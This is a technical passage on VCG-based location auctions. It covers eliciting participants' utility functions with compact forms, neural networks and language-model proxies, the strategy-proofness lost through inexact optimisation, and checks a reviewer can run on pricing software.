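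The proof does work if the town knows each voter's coefficient from another source and uses the reports only to learn how voters want to split the budget. Otherwise, the lie can save a voter no more than the VCG price of the budget it leads to, and these prices become small in a large population. In both cases, the town must specify the benefit and pain functions, a requirement that Wagner and Meir call the obvious shortcoming of their model. If the town assumes that pain grows with the square root of the payment but it actually grows in proportion to the payment, the town will convert the prices incorrectly even if every voter is honest.

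## Getting a utility function from each participant

The auction needs a money value from each participant for every point in the location space, and few people have such a function ready. A household may know that it wants the playground near the school and away from the main road, but not how much each point on the map is worth to it. If the organiser gets the functions wrong, the town can build on the wrong site even if everybody was honest.

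### Formats for a bid

The shortest useful form has each participant report a peak and a strength, the number that multiplies the squared distance from the peak. On a map, that takes three numbers. Five numbers can also describe a household that minds moving in some directions more than others, such as one beside a diagonal river. Participants don't need to report how much their best site is worth, because the chosen site and the prices depend only on differences in value between points. Adding 50 to a household's value for every point changes neither.

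| Format | What it can express | Numbers on a map | Numbers in ten dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak and strength | One round hill | 3 | 11 |
| Peak and general quadratic loss | One hill, steeper in some directions | 5 | 65 |
| Table with 101 points per axis | Anything wider than the gaps in the grid | 10,201 | about 10²⁰ |
| Program | Anything its author can write as code | One program | One program |
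| Model fitted to answers | What the model can represent and the answers reveal | One per question | One per question |

A short form causes trouble when a participant's preferences don't fit it. Suppose a parent has children at schools at 0 and 10 on a road, and loses the squared distance from the site to the nearer school. The form accepts only one peak, so the parent can't fill it in honestly. If the only other household has its peak at 2, the parent should report 0, which puts the site at 1, where the parent loses 1 and pays 1. Reporting 10 would put the site at 6, where the parent loses 16 and pays 16. But if the other household's peak is at 8, the parent should report 10. The parent's best report depends on the other household's peak, so the auction is no longer strategy-proof for this parent.

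The town could let each household list several hills and set the household's value for each site to the height of the tallest hill there. The XOR bid, a standard format in auctions that sell many items at once, works in a similar way. As Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, a bidder lists some packages with a value for each, and any other package is worth as much as the most valuable listed package it contains.

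The choice of format also affects fairness. Brero, Lubin and Seuken (2019) argue in *Machine Learning-powered Iterative Combinatorial Auctions* that valuations in spectrum auctions, where governments sell radio frequencies, are too complicated for any one compact format, and that a particular format may favour one bidder over another. Similarly, a form that allows only one peak favours households whose children all go to the same school.

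A table avoids assumptions about the shape of the utility function but leaves out whatever falls between its points. On a map with coordinates from 0 to 9 and a grid spacing of 1, a household fills in 100 values. If its loss is the squared distance, linear interpolation overstates the loss by at most 0.5. But the table can miss a pond or driveway narrower than the spacing.

A program suits a fund manager who already has a spreadsheet that values any mix of assets. It doesn't distort the manager's preferences, provided the spreadsheet reflects them. But the organiser learns the values only at the points where it runs the program, so it has to search for the best point.

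### A neural network for each participant

*A Neural Network Auction For Group Decision Making Over a Continuous Space* trains a separate neural network for each participant and uses it as that participant's bid. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters.

1. The system draws a number of random points from the location space and asks the participant for a value at each. People can answer through a graphical interface, or supply code that the system runs at those points.
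2. It adjusts the network's parameters to make the squared differences between the network's outputs and the participant's answers as small as possible.
3. The participant sends the parameters to the centre. The method of turning parameters back into a function is public, so the centre can calculate the participant's value at any point.
4. The centre adds up the networks and looks for the highest point of the total by gradient ascent. It starts somewhere and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction in which the total rises fastest. Networks suit this method because the centre can calculate their slope at any point.
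5. The centre repeats the search with each participant left out and charges VCG prices.

Bachrach and colleagues choose neural networks because a large enough network can approximate arbitrarily complicated functions, so the designer doesn't have to restrict people's preferences in advance. However, this guarantees only that suitable parameters exist. Whether training finds them depends on which points the system asks about and how many.

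The four-page paper describes a demonstration. It doesn't specify how many questions each participant should answer, and it reports no measurements of welfare, fitting error or honesty. Its claim that nobody gains by lying depends on the VCG formula, which assumes exact utility functions and exact searches. The paper leaves open how to make sure the search finds the highest point, whether networks designed for particular kinds of decision would work better, and whether such networks could also represent preferences in ordinary votes.

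### Why random questions miss the important points

A random point on a square map has a 4% chance of landing within a tenth of the map's width of the best site on both axes, so it takes about 25 questions to get one that close. In ten dimensions the chance is about one in ten million. But if the organiser knows that a loss is quadratic, 66 well-chosen values determine the whole function in ten dimensions. This is one more than in the table because the answers also include the value at the peak. A flexible network does not have the shape built in and has to learn it from the answers.

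Suppose a household would gain 100 from a playground within 0.5 of a grandparent's house and nothing from a playground anywhere else on a map whose coordinates both run from 0 to 9. The circle around the grandparent's house covers about 1% of the map. If the household is asked about 100 random sites, there is a 38% chance that none is inside the circle. The household then answers 0 every time, and the network can match every answer by predicting 0 everywhere. Its average error over the map is about 1, but its error inside the circle is 100.

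A simulation of the 2014 Canadian spectrum auction shows how large this effect can be. In *Prices, Bids, Values*, Soumalias, Heiss and colleagues (2024) fitted neural networks to simulated bidders' values for 60 random packages of licences. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always guesses the average. The networks' R² was 0.73 on other random packages but −10.07 on packages the bidders would want to buy at some set of prices, where the average error was more than four times as large.

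Only the errors at two points limit how much welfare the group can lose. Brero and colleagues prove this for auctions of several items, and the proof works unchanged for locations. Let x̂ be the best site according to the fitted functions and x* the best site in truth. The welfare the group loses by choosing x̂ is the sum of three differences:

(true total at x* − fitted total at x*) + (fitted total at x* − fitted total at x̂) + (fitted total at x̂ − true total at x̂)

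The middle difference can't be positive, because x̂ has the highest fitted total. So if each of the three households' fitted functions is off by at most 1 at both points, the playground's total loss is at most 84, compared with the minimum of 78. It makes sense to ask mostly about sites that look good for the group.

### Choosing the next question from the answers so far

Brero and colleagues designed an auction that does this for spectrum licences. It first asks each bidder to value some random packages and fits a model to the answers. It then finds the division of the licences with the highest predicted total value and asks each bidder to value the package they would get. Because VCG prices depend on what would happen without each bidder, it repeats this step with each bidder left out in turn. The cycle continues until it reaches a limit, such as 500 questions per bidder. The final division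 and payments are based only on the bidders' answers, not on the model's predictions.

The models are kernel regressions. A kernel is a formula for how similar two points are, and the prediction for a new point is a weighted sum of its similarities to the points already asked about. With a Gaussian kernel, similarity fades with distance, so an answer about one site mostly affects the predictions for nearby sites. A quadratic kernel assumes the utility function has a simpler overall shape. In a simulation with 18 licences, the quadratic kernel had a larger average error than an exponential kernel (15.1 against 11.5), but its predictions led to 92.6% of the highest possible welfare, compared with 84.7% for the exponential kernel. One reason is that the computer found the best division of the licences almost instantly with the quadratic kernel, but reached a one-minute time limit with the exponential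 kernel.

Brero and colleagues compared the full auction with the combinatorial clock auction, which governments have used to sell spectrum. In a clock auction, the auctioneer raises prices round by round and asks bidders which package they want. In a simulation with 98 licences and ten bidders who answered honestly, the full auction reached 96.4% of the highest possible welfare and the clock auction reached 94.2%. In an 18-licence simulation where most bidders wanted only a few packages, the clock auction did slightly better, with 99.9% against 99.6%.

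The clock auction's questions can be adapted to locations. Suppose the town tells C that a site costs 6 for every unit it lies north of the street. C would choose (0, 6), because a site any farther north would add more to the price than it would take off C's loss. If C's losses were twice as steep, C would choose (0, 7.5). If the town knows C's peak and knows that the loss is a multiple of squared distance, it can work out C's strength from one answer. The town also learns that no other site is better for C at those prices, whereas it would learn about only one site by asking for the value of (0, 6).

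Prices that rise steadily in one direction cannot reveal a participant's full utility function, though. The parent with schools at both ends of the road would always choose one of the ends, so the town would never learn how bad the middle is. *Prices, Bids, Values* proves that in some auctions, no number of questions about what participants would choose at such prices can secure much more than half of the possible welfare. A single question about the value of the right package can close the gap. Lahaie's *A Kernel-Based Iterative Combinatorial Auction* instead uses prices that become more detailed when simple ones don't settle the auction. In the road example, the town could offer a discount for the middle, and the parent would take it once it exceeded 25.

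Soumalias and colleagues combine both kinds of question. In their comparison, each auction could ask each bidder up to 100 questions. The only other auction they compared that learns from answers to price questions comes from *Machine Learning-Powered Combinatorial Clock Auction* (2023).

| Auction | Questions | Welfare lost, 18 licences | Welfare lost, 98 licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard clock auction | Prices | 17.4% | 7.5% |
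| Clock auction with fitted models | Prices | 8.4% | 6.9% |
| Auction with fitted models | Values | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Combined auction | 40 on prices, then 60 on values | 0.04% | 4.8% |

Asking bidders about values before prices, rather than after, lowered welfare by up to 5 percentage points. Switching from prices to values can also cause a problem. A bidder who accepts a package at a price of 20 has shown only that it is worth at least 20 to them. If the auction compares such minimums with exact values, it can favour a package only because its exact value is known. In the 98-licence simulation, welfare fell by 7.3 percentage points at the switch unless the auction first asked each bidder for the exact value of the package they were about to get.

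Starting with prices and then asking about particular points should also help with locations, since the advantage depends on where the informative points lie. The percentages don't carry over. A bidder who wins no licences gets a value of 0, so 96% of the possible welfare is a meaningful figure. Values for a playground site have no such zero, and adding 50 to everyone's values would change the percentage without changing anything else. Locations are easier in one respect, because everybody shares the same outcome. The town can ask all the households about the same site, and it could choose any site it asks about, whereas an auctioneer can only use bidders' packages that fit together.

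### Answers that steer the questions

When the next question depends on earlier answers, a participant can lie to get a better question. Brero and colleagues give an example with two items and two questions per bidder. Bidder 1 values item A at 2, item B at 1.1 and both together at 2. Bidder 2 values either item at 1 and both at 2. Bidder 1's first question is about B. If bidder 1 says 1.1, bidder 1 never gets a question about A alone and wins B at a price of 1, a gain of 0.1. If bidder 1 lies and says 0.9, the model no longer predicts that bidder 1 will win B, and the next question is about A. Bidder 1 then wins A at a price of 1, a gain of 1.

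A parent could do the same with two schools. If the town has asked only about sites near one of them, the parent can understate the value of those sites so that the town looks elsewhere. Brero and colleagues remove this motive by letting bidders volunteer a few values at the start. The parent could then tell the town about the other school.

Participants might also steer the questions that go to others. C's price depends on the best site for A and B, so C would benefit if the town did not find it. Brero and colleagues therefore generate some of the questions without using the answers of the bidder whose price is being set. They prove that honesty is each bidder's best strategy if all the others are honest, assuming that a bidder cannot affect what the others could achieve without that bidder and that the auction finds the best division when everyone is honest. This guarantee is weaker than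 strategy-proofness, and they acknowledge that neither assumption holds perfectly in practice.

They also tested one kind of lie, in which a simulated bidder tried to lower its price by exaggerating the value of packages it did not expect to win. Even with information that no real bidder would have, it made no statistically significant gain at any of four levels of exaggeration. This is somewhat reassuring, but other lies might work better. The neural-network auction avoids the problem entirely by drawing its questions at random, regardless of the answers, but as a result it asks mostly about sites that nobody wants.

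### Honest mistakes

Participants who want to tell the truth can still get their values wrong. Suppose C accidentally doubles all its values. The playground moves to (1.5, 4.5), as it did when the town gave C a weight of 2, but C doesn't get the discount that came with the weight. Although the playground is closer, C ends up 7.5 worse off.

People also find it hard to answer questions about prices. Brero and colleagues cite experiments in which people asked to pick their best package at given prices tended to consider only a few packages they had selected beforehand, losing between 4% and 11% of the possible welfare. A household given a price for every point on the map might likewise consider only a few places, such as its own street and the school.

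One remedy is to let bidders give an upper and a lower bound for each value, as *iMLCA* (2020) does. As long as the true values lie within these bounds, the auction's guaranteed limit on lost welfare is no weaker than with exact values.

Another remedy is to ask people to compare two options. Comparing two sites alone shows only which one a household prefers, so the questions have to include money. The town might ask whether C would rather have the playground at (0, 9), or have it at (2, 3) and receive 30. C loses 40 at (2, 3), so it chooses (0, 9), and the town learns that the difference is more than 30. Seven such questions can narrow a difference known to be between 0 and 128 to a range of 1. These questions cover only one pair of sites, so the method works best with a short form that has few numbers to determine.

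### Language models that answer for people

A language model can answer hundreds of questions from one written description. A parent might explain where the children go to school and which roads they aren't allowed to cross, and the model could then estimate how the parent would feel about any site.

*LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on university course schedules. Business schools already use a system in which students give each course a value, but students make mistakes when using it. The researchers simulated students who made mistakes at the rate seen in a laboratory experiment. One language model described each student's true values in a paragraph without numbers, and another read the paragraph and answered about 300 questions about which of two schedules the student would prefer. The system then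 fitted a model of the student's values to both the values the student reported and the answers. Courses had unlimited seats, so the test measured only how well the system learned preferences.

The students' schedules were worth 19.3% more to them on average than schedules based on the form alone, but 26% of the students did worse. An earlier system that asked the students themselves 20 such questions gained 14.2%. The language model's answers were right about 72% of the time when it worked through a fixed series of steps, and about 60% when it didn't.

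To see how accurate the answers have to be, the researchers replaced the language model with a simulation that made mistakes at random. At 60% accuracy the gain shrank to about 4%, and at 55% the students were 14% worse off than with the form alone. At 70% the gain was 26.5%, more than the real language model achieved with slightly higher accuracy. The real model's mistakes may have tended to be in the same direction and so not averaged out, although the difference could also be due to chance.

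Huang and colleagues used language models to represent bidders in auctions of six items, such as jams or electric scooters. They simulated 27 bidders in groups of three. A standard method without a language model needed ten exchanges with each bidder to reach 75% of the possible welfare, and a language model that only chose the questions did no better. A language model that also guessed the values of packages it had not asked about needed four exchanges, and one that began with an open question needed two. GPT-4o mini played both the bidders and their representatives, which may have made the guessing easier. If the auction must find the best possible outcome, the representatives eventually have to return to exact questions.

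Both studies used small models from 2024, and newer ones should make fewer mistakes. Soumalias and colleagues also tried a stronger model, which got more than 80% of the comparisons right before they stopped the trial because of the cost. But they found that the models were weakest when an answer depended on a numerical trade-off. Such mistakes matter more in a location auction than in course allocation, because the auction uses the sizes of the numbers to set what people pay.

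The representatives in the study by Huang and colleagues also reduced their guesses by a quarter so that bidders would not overpay. In the playground auction, if C's representative guessed C's function correctly and then reduced it by a quarter, the site would move from (2, 3) to about (2.2, 2.5), farther from C. If C knew about the reduction, C would gain by exaggerating to the representative. Huang and colleagues assume that bidders describe their preferences honestly, and note that a profitable lie is hard to define in free text.

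The town also cannot count on a language model to bid honestly, even when the model knows the values. In Vickrey's second-price auction for a single object, the best bid is always one's own value. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) measured how far language models' bids strayed from the values they were given, and collected 21,990 of the models' written plans. Bids strayed farthest when the plan followed no rule based on the value. Some remedies, such as laying out the payoffs as a tree, had no significant effect in a check across four models. A town that uses language models is therefore better off asking them only for values and leaving the rest to the auction software.

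## Finding the best point and the prices by computer

Once the organiser has a function for every participant, a computer has to find the point where the sum of the functions is largest, then repeat the search with each participant left out in turn. The proof that nobody gains by lying assumes that the main search finds the true maximum. If it doesn't, a participant who knows how the search works may profit from a false report.

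### One peak or several

The search is easy if every valuation is concave, like the squared losses in the playground example, and the map has no holes or dents. A sum of concave functions is also concave, so it has no lower peak where a search could get stuck, and gradient ascent reaches the best point from any start. The slope at the stopping point limits how much better any other point can be, because a concave function never rises above its tangent. On a square map with sides of 9, no two points are more than 12.8 apart, so if the slope is 0.01, no point is better by more than 0.13.

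Neural networks fitted to people's answers usually aren't concave, which can cause trouble even with two households on a road from 0 to 10. To household 1, a playground at 8 is worth 9, and the value falls by 3 for each unit away from 8. A playground at 2 is worth 4 to them, and the value falls by 2 for each unit away from 2. To household 2, a playground at 2 is worth 6, falling by 2 per unit, and one at 8 is worth 3, falling by 1 per unit. No site is worth less than zero to either household.

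| Site | Value to household 1 | Value to household 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 9 | 3 | 12 |

Gradient ascent starting at 3 moves to 2 and stops there, where the total value is 10, although the total at 8 is 12. Household 1 pays nothing, because 2 is also the best site for household 2, and ends up with a net value of 4.

Household 1 can do better by hiding its hill at 2 and reporting a value that rises by 3 per unit up to 8. The total now slopes upwards from 3 towards 8, so the search ends at 8. Household 1 pays 6 − 3 = 3 for the harm to household 2 and keeps 9 − 3 = 6. It gains 2 by lying, which equals the welfare that the search missed when the reports were honest.

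Nisan and Ronen (2007), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, call an auction VCG-based if it uses the VCG price formula with any search method, exact or not. They prove that, as in the exact auction, a participant's utility is the total welfare at the chosen point, calculated from their true valuation and everybody else's reports, plus a term they can't influence. A participant therefore gains by lying only if the lie leads the search to a point with a higher total, and the gain is at most the amount by which the search would otherwise have fallen short of the highest possible total.

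Household 1, whose lie raised the total from 10 to 12, knew the starting point and household 2's values. A participant who guesses these wrong can send the search to a worse site. Nisan and Ronen also point out that several participants who each try to help the search can together leave the group worse off than if all had been honest.

Their simplest example is a faulty version of Vickrey's auction, in which the second-highest bidder wins and pays the third-highest bid. Alice values the object at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million. If they all bid honestly, Bob wins and pays $1 million. Alice would therefore like to bid just below Bob, Bob would then like to bid just below Alice, and Carol may end up winning. No bidder has a strategy that is best whatever the others do.

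### Almost every inexact search rewards some lie

Nisan and Ronen show that even a good search can leave room for such lies, both in auctions of several items and in a class of problems where the organiser wants the cheapest way to get a job done, such as sending a film across a network of privately owned links. If a VCG-based auction of several items is strategy-proof, its search must always find the best outcome among all those it ever returns, except perhaps when outcomes tie.

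The proof is easiest to follow for a finite list of sites that households may value in any way. Suppose the search returns site x for the true valuations, although site y has the highest total of all the sites the search can return. Then the search must return y for some other set of reports.

1. Start from those other reports. Household 1 switches to its true valuation plus an enormous bonus for y. It could still get y by going back to its old report, so in a strategy-proof auction the search must keep returning y. The other households then switch in the same way, one at a time, and the search returns y each time.
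2. Each household in turn now drops its bonus. It could still get y by leaving the bonus in its report, and y has the highest total, so the search must return y again.
3. In the end all the households report their true valuations and the search returns y, which contradicts the assumption that it returns x.

Nisan and Ronen assume a finite set of outcomes, and the argument works only if participants could have a tall hill anywhere, so it doesn't settle every case on a continuous map. Still, a designer has little reason to expect gradient ascent to be an exception, since a participant can profit by lying in the road example.

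### Exact search over a fixed list of points

A search is called maximal-in-range if it always finds the best point in a list fixed before any report arrives. With VCG prices, such a search is strategy-proof because it is the ordinary auction with a smaller set of locations. The list can be a grid, a set of random points, or the sites the planning office has already surveyed.

On the road, the town could announce the sites 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10. The best is 7.5, with a total of 10. Household 1 pays 2.5 and household 2 pays nothing. The group gets the same total as with gradient ascent, but no household can gain by lying, because no report can move the playground to 8.

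The loss from using a grid has a simple limit. Let s be the distance between neighbouring grid points along each axis, m the number of dimensions, and L the Lipschitz constant of total welfare, which is the most that the total can change per unit of distance. The point farthest from the grid lies in the middle of a cell, at a distance of half the cell's diagonal, or s√m/2. The best grid point is therefore worse than the best point on the map by at most

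L × s × √m / 2

On the road, L is 4 and s is 2.5, so the loss is at most 5. The actual loss is 2. The limit is much higher than the actual loss where the total has a smooth, rounded top. For the three households on a square map with coordinates from 0 to 9, L is about 55. A spacing of 0.1 gives a limit of 3.9, but the actual loss is never more than 0.015 if the best point lies inside the map.

A grid also makes the searches that leave out one participant fast. The organiser calculates each participant's value at every grid point once, stores the results in a table with one column per participant, and subtracts participant i's column from the sum of all columns to get the total without i. On a map with 91 × 91 = 8,281 points, a hundred participants need 828,100 values. From these a computer can find all 101 maxima, one with everyone included and one without each participant. As with the tables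 that participants might fill in, the number of points becomes unmanageable beyond a few dimensions.

In other auctions, choosing from a fixed list can lose much more welfare. Dobzinski and Nisan (2006), in *Approximations by Computationally-Efficient VCG-Based Mechanisms*, study the sale of many identical items. To sell a million items to ten bidders, their auction groups the items into 100 bundles of 10,000 and finds the best way to hand out whole bundles. This always achieves at least half of the best possible welfare, and they show that no VCG-based auction can guarantee more without an impractical amount of communication. In *Mechanisms for Multi-Unit Auctions* (2014), they come arbitrarily close to the best welfare when each bidder submits only a short list of quantities and prices. Locations are easier in low dimensions because neighbouring points on a map usually have similar values.

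Dobzinski and Nisan also explain that rounding the quantities bidders can receive shortens the list of outcomes and keeps the auction strategy-proof. Rounding the bids doesn't keep it strategy-proof, because the search then no longer finds the best outcome for the original bids. A town may likewise round the possible sites to the nearest ten metres, but it shouldn't round the households' values to speed up the search.

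The computer can also search a coarse grid first and then a finer one around the winner. The list of possible points then depends on the reports, so a participant may gain by lying to influence the first stage. But the final point is at least as good as the best point on the coarse grid, so a lie can't gain more than L × s × √m / 2, with s taken from the coarse grid. The town may accept this small possible gain from lying in return for a better site.

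### How much a lie can gain

A similar limit applies to errors in the fitted functions. Let f_i be the function that the organiser fits to participant i's honest answers, and let F be the sum of the other participants' fitted functions. Suppose that f_i is within e of the true valuation v_i everywhere in the location space, and that the search always finds a point whose fitted total is within d of the highest.

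1. Let x be the point that the search finds when i is honest. Leaving aside the term that i can't influence, i's utility is v_i(x) + F(x), which is at least f_i(x) + F(x) − e.
2. The search is within d of the highest fitted total, so this is at least the maximum of f_i + F, minus d, minus e.
3. The maximum of f_i + F is at most e lower than the maximum of v_i + F. So an honest participant gets at least the maximum of v_i + F, minus d, minus 2e.
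4. No lie can get i more than the maximum of v_i + F.

So a lie can gain at most d + 2e. If the search is within d = 0.5 of the best total and the fit is within e = 0.25, a lie can gain at most 1. Errors in the other participants' functions don't affect i's incentives, but they lower welfare. In the road example d is 2 and e is 0, so household 1's lie gained the maximum of 2.

Kothari, Parkes and Suri (2005) give a precedent for the search part of this limit in *Approximately-strategyproof and tractable multi-unit auctions*. Their search always achieves at least 1/(1 + ε) of the best total V, where the designer chooses ε. They show that no bidder can then gain more than εV/(1 + ε) by lying. With V = 12 and ε = 0.2, the search reaches at least 10, and no bidder can gain more than 2, as in the road example.

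It is much harder to find e than d. People who train a neural network usually measure its mean squared error, which is an average over sample points, while e is the largest error anywhere. The average can be small even when the error at some point is large, as with the household that wanted the playground near a grandparent's house, and the search for the highest total tends to find points where the network overestimates the valuation. To bound e, the organiser has to assume something about the true valuation. If neither the valuation nor the network changes by more than M per unit of distance, and the two are within δ of each other at every point of a grid with spacing s, then e is at most δ + M × s × √m. A participant has to answer questions about every grid point, so this method is practical only for small maps or short forms.

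In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2025) obtain such a limit from comparisons. In their model, an electricity grid operator asks consumers which of two changes to their heating or cooling they would rather accept. Each consumer's cost is a weighted sum of known features, and only the weights are private. Consumers sometimes choose the worse option, but less often when the difference between the two is bigger.

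After K questions per consumer, the gain from lying is, with high probability, at most an amount proportional to 1/√K, so halving this bound takes four times as many questions. An honest consumer can lose at most the same amount, and the total cost exceeds the best possible by at most about that amount times the number of consumers. The number of questions needed depends on the number of features, not the number of outcomes. A squared loss on a map, with an unknown peak and strength, has three features, and questions about six well-chosen pairs of sites are enough if the organiser repeats them often. The repetition is a weak point with real people, who may remember their earlier answers.

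Landolt and colleagues simulated consumers who answered as if their cost weights were 0.1 or 0.2 higher or lower than their true weights, which ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. After 1,000 questions, the best of these lies gained 0.03 in the worst run with VCG prices, and 0.22 when the operator paid consumers their estimated costs. The simulation tested only four kinds of lies, so the theorem is better evidence. The theorem assumes exact optimisation, which makes d zero, and more questions won't remove the error if the true costs don't fit the chosen features.

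Other work gives similar but weaker guarantees. *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Unknown Environments* (2025) studies an organiser who learns over many rounds, and proves that the average gain per round from misreporting tends to zero. In *Data-Driven Mechanism Design* (2024), the organiser applies VCG prices to an estimate based on data. If the others are honest, the most that a participant can gain by lying shrinks to zero as the estimate improves.

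### Searches for larger problems

When a grid would need too many points, the simplest method is to run gradient ascent from many random starts and keep the best result, as *A Neural Network Auction For Group Decision Making Over a Continuous Space* suggests. This takes little computation and works in many dimensions. On the road, half of all starts lead to 8, so the chance that ten random starts all miss it is 1 in 1,024. But if only 1% of starts lead to the highest peak, 300 starts still miss it about 5% of the time. The organiser doesn't know this percentage, so the method gives no value for d. Participants can also change the percentage by reporting a wide hill instead of a narrow one.

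Global optimisers with a certificate do supply d, since they return a point together with a guaranteed limit on how much better any other point could be. *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* (Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz, 2021) analyses a method that needs to know L or an upper bound on it. The method divides the space into cells and calculates the total at the centre of each. The total elsewhere in a cell can exceed the total at its centre by at most L times the distance from the centre to the farthest point of the cell. This gives an upper bound on the total in each cell, and the method keeps splitting the cell with the highest bound.

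On the road, the method starts by calculating the total at 5, which is 0. Since L is 4 and no site is more than 5 units away, no total can exceed 20. After eleven calculations, the best site found is 8.125, with a total of 11.5, and no site can have a total above 12.5, so the search can stop with d = 1. A grid with the same guarantee would need 20 points. The method saves work by skipping parts of the road. For example, it ignores the stretch from 2.5 to 5 after a single calculation at 3.75 shows that no total there exceeds 8.

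Proving that a point is nearly the best can take far more computation than finding it. Bachoc and colleagues give the example of a constant function. Every point is a maximum, but to rule out a higher value elsewhere, the method has to cover the whole space with something like a grid. In such cases, the number of calculations for an accuracy of ε grows roughly like (L/ε)^m, so these proofs become impractical in high dimensions unless most of the space is clearly bad.

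The organiser also needs a trustworthy value for L. For a neural network, it can derive one from the network itself. In *GEMNET*, Wang, Jiang and Parkes (2024) use a similar approach for networks that set auction prices. They adjust the prices on a grid of possible bids, with a safety margin based on how fast the network's output can change, and prove that the auction then works for all the bids in between.

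### Letting participants improve the search

Nisan and Ronen propose a different remedy, the second-chance mechanism, which lets participants help the search openly.

1. The organiser publishes the search method and a time limit.
2. Each participant submits a valuation and, if they like, an appeal. This is a small program that takes everybody's reports and produces altered reports for the search to try.
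3. The organiser runs the search on the original reports and on the output of each appeal. It judges all the resulting points by the original reports and chooses the one with the highest total.
4. Participants pay VCG prices. The left-out term in participant i's price must not depend on i's valuation or on i's appeal.

Household 1 could report its true valuation, with an appeal that makes the search treat the value as rising steadily towards 8. The search then returns 2 for the original reports and 8 for the appeal. The total is 10 at 2 and 12 at 8, so the organiser chooses 8. Household 1 gets the same 6 as it would by lying. If the appeal had led to a worse site, the organiser would have ignored it.

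If everybody is honest, the result is never worse than the search alone would have found. Nisan and Ronen show that a participant who has studied only the search method, and not the other participants' appeals, can submit an honest report with an appeal and know of no situation in which a different submission would do better. This requires a time limit long enough for the appeal to test the lies the participant has in mind. They leave open whether a participant who knows a lot about the others' appeals could profit from a lie that makes those appeals work better.

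In a location auction, an appeal could simply be a starting point for the ascent, such as "the field next to the school". Most households could suggest one, but writing a program that alters other people's valuations takes specialist skill.

### Prices that go wrong

Errors in the left-out searches can make prices wrong even when the chosen site is right. Suppose the main search on the road correctly finds 8. To set household 2's price, the organiser has to find the best site for household 1 alone. If this search starts at 3, it stops at 2, where household 1's value is 4, and misses site 8, where its value is 9. Household 2's price is then 4 − 9 = −5, so the town pays household 2 when the correct price is zero.

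Household 2 still has no reason to lie, because the left-out value of 4 doesn't depend on its report, but the town loses money. A programmer who notices the negative price may add the chosen point to the left-out search, which seems sensible because the search missed a better point. The left-out value then rises to 9 and the price to zero.

This repair gives household 2 a reason to lie. The left-out value is now 9 if the playground goes to 8 and 4 if it goes to 2, so both sites are free for household 2. By claiming that a playground at 2 is worth 12 to it instead of 6, household 2 raises the reported total there to 16 and gets its favourite site. Its gain rises from 3 to 6, while the group's total falls from 12 to 10. At the correct price of 5 for site 2, the lie would have left household 2 with a gain of 1.

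Raising every negative price to zero has the same effect. Using the chosen point to start each search that leaves out one participant, which saves time, can also have this effect. In each case, a participant's report affects the term that the proof assumes it can't affect.

The opposite error hurts participants. If the main search stops at 2 but the left-out search correctly finds that household 1 could get 9 at site 8, household 2 pays 9 − 4 = 5 for a site worth 6 to it, and would have been better off with the playground at 8 and no payment. Nisan and Ronen add the points from the left-out searches to the main search. The organiser then compares 2 and 8, finds the higher total at 8, and charges household 2 nothing. An honest participant now always does at least as well as if the others had built at the point from their own search and charged that participant nothing. This repair is safe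 because it changes only the choice of the point, but it can still leave some prices negative.

One sound way to avoid negative prices is to use the same fixed list of points for all the searches. Every search that leaves out a participant then includes the chosen point, whatever anyone reports, so the best point it finds for the others can't be worse for them than the chosen one. For the same reason, the auctioneer never pays out money in the auction by Brero and colleagues, which computes the outcome and all the prices from one finite set of reported values. That set depends on the bidders' earlier answers, however, so it doesn't give the full guarantee of a fixed list.

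The other way is to use a certificate, replacing the best total that the left-out search has found with the upper limit that the optimiser has proved. This limit depends only on the other participants' reports, and the price can't be negative because the others' total at the chosen point can't exceed the limit. Each participant overpays by at most the gap between the limit and the best total found.

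### Checks for a reviewer

A reviewer can start by testing the software on cases with known answers. For the three households with squared losses, it should return (2, 3) and prices of 6.5, 12.5 and 20. For the road example, it should return 8, with a price of 3 for household 1 and zero for household 2. If the software passes the first test but fails the second, its search can't handle several peaks.

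The reviewer next checks whether a participant's report affects their own left-out value. The reviewer changes that report many times, keeps everything else the same, including the random starting points, and compares the left-out values. They should match to the last digit. If they don't, the software may be reusing the chosen point or drawing new starting points in each run.

That check misses software that computes the left-out value correctly and then raises negative prices to zero. Checking the price lists catches this error too. As Wang and colleagues note, any strategy-proof mechanism gives each participant their best option from a price list that doesn't depend on their own report. The reviewer can therefore calculate household 2's prices for many points and see whether an honest report gets it the point it prefers at those prices. When the software raises negative prices to zero,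 sites 2 and 8 are both free, but an honest household 2 gets 8, which it likes less.

If the prices pass these tests, the reviewer doesn't have to think up lies to try, because by Nisan and Ronen's result no lie can gain more than the welfare that the search has missed. The reviewer can estimate the missed welfare by running a much longer search on the same total and seeing how much it improves on the official result. An optimiser with a certificate gives a limit that covers every possible lie for that set of reports. If the functions are fitted, the limit rises by 2e. The reviewer should repeat this for many simulated groups, including some with narrow peaks.

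Searching directly for profitable lies is also useful, and it is the main test for auctions in which a neural network sets the outcome and the prices, since Nisan and Ronen's result doesn't apply to them. The usual method starts from several random false reports and improves each by gradient ascent on the participant's true utility. The largest gain it finds is called the regret.

*Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this test can greatly underestimate how much a bidder gains by lying. It examines published auction networks with three bidders and ten items. For a network called RegretFormer, the test found a gain of 0.005 with the original settings, which used a single starting report. With 300 starting reports and smaller steps, it found 0.144, 28 times as much. For another network, ALGnet, going from 100 steps to 2,000 raised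 the measured gain 33-fold. With five bidders, the most thorough search took 217 hours. *Differentiable Combinatorial Auction Design* (2026) describes its own figure as empirical and warns that more starts or steps can reveal a more profitable lie.

You et al. suggest a cross-check on gradient ascent that takes little computation. The reviewer changes one number in a participant's report at a time, tries a fine range of values for it, and records the participant's largest gain. For a household on a map, the numbers might be the two coordinates of its peak and its strength. Every gain found this way is real, so if gradient ascent reports a smaller gain than the largest one recorded, it has missed a more profitable lie and needs more starts or more steps.

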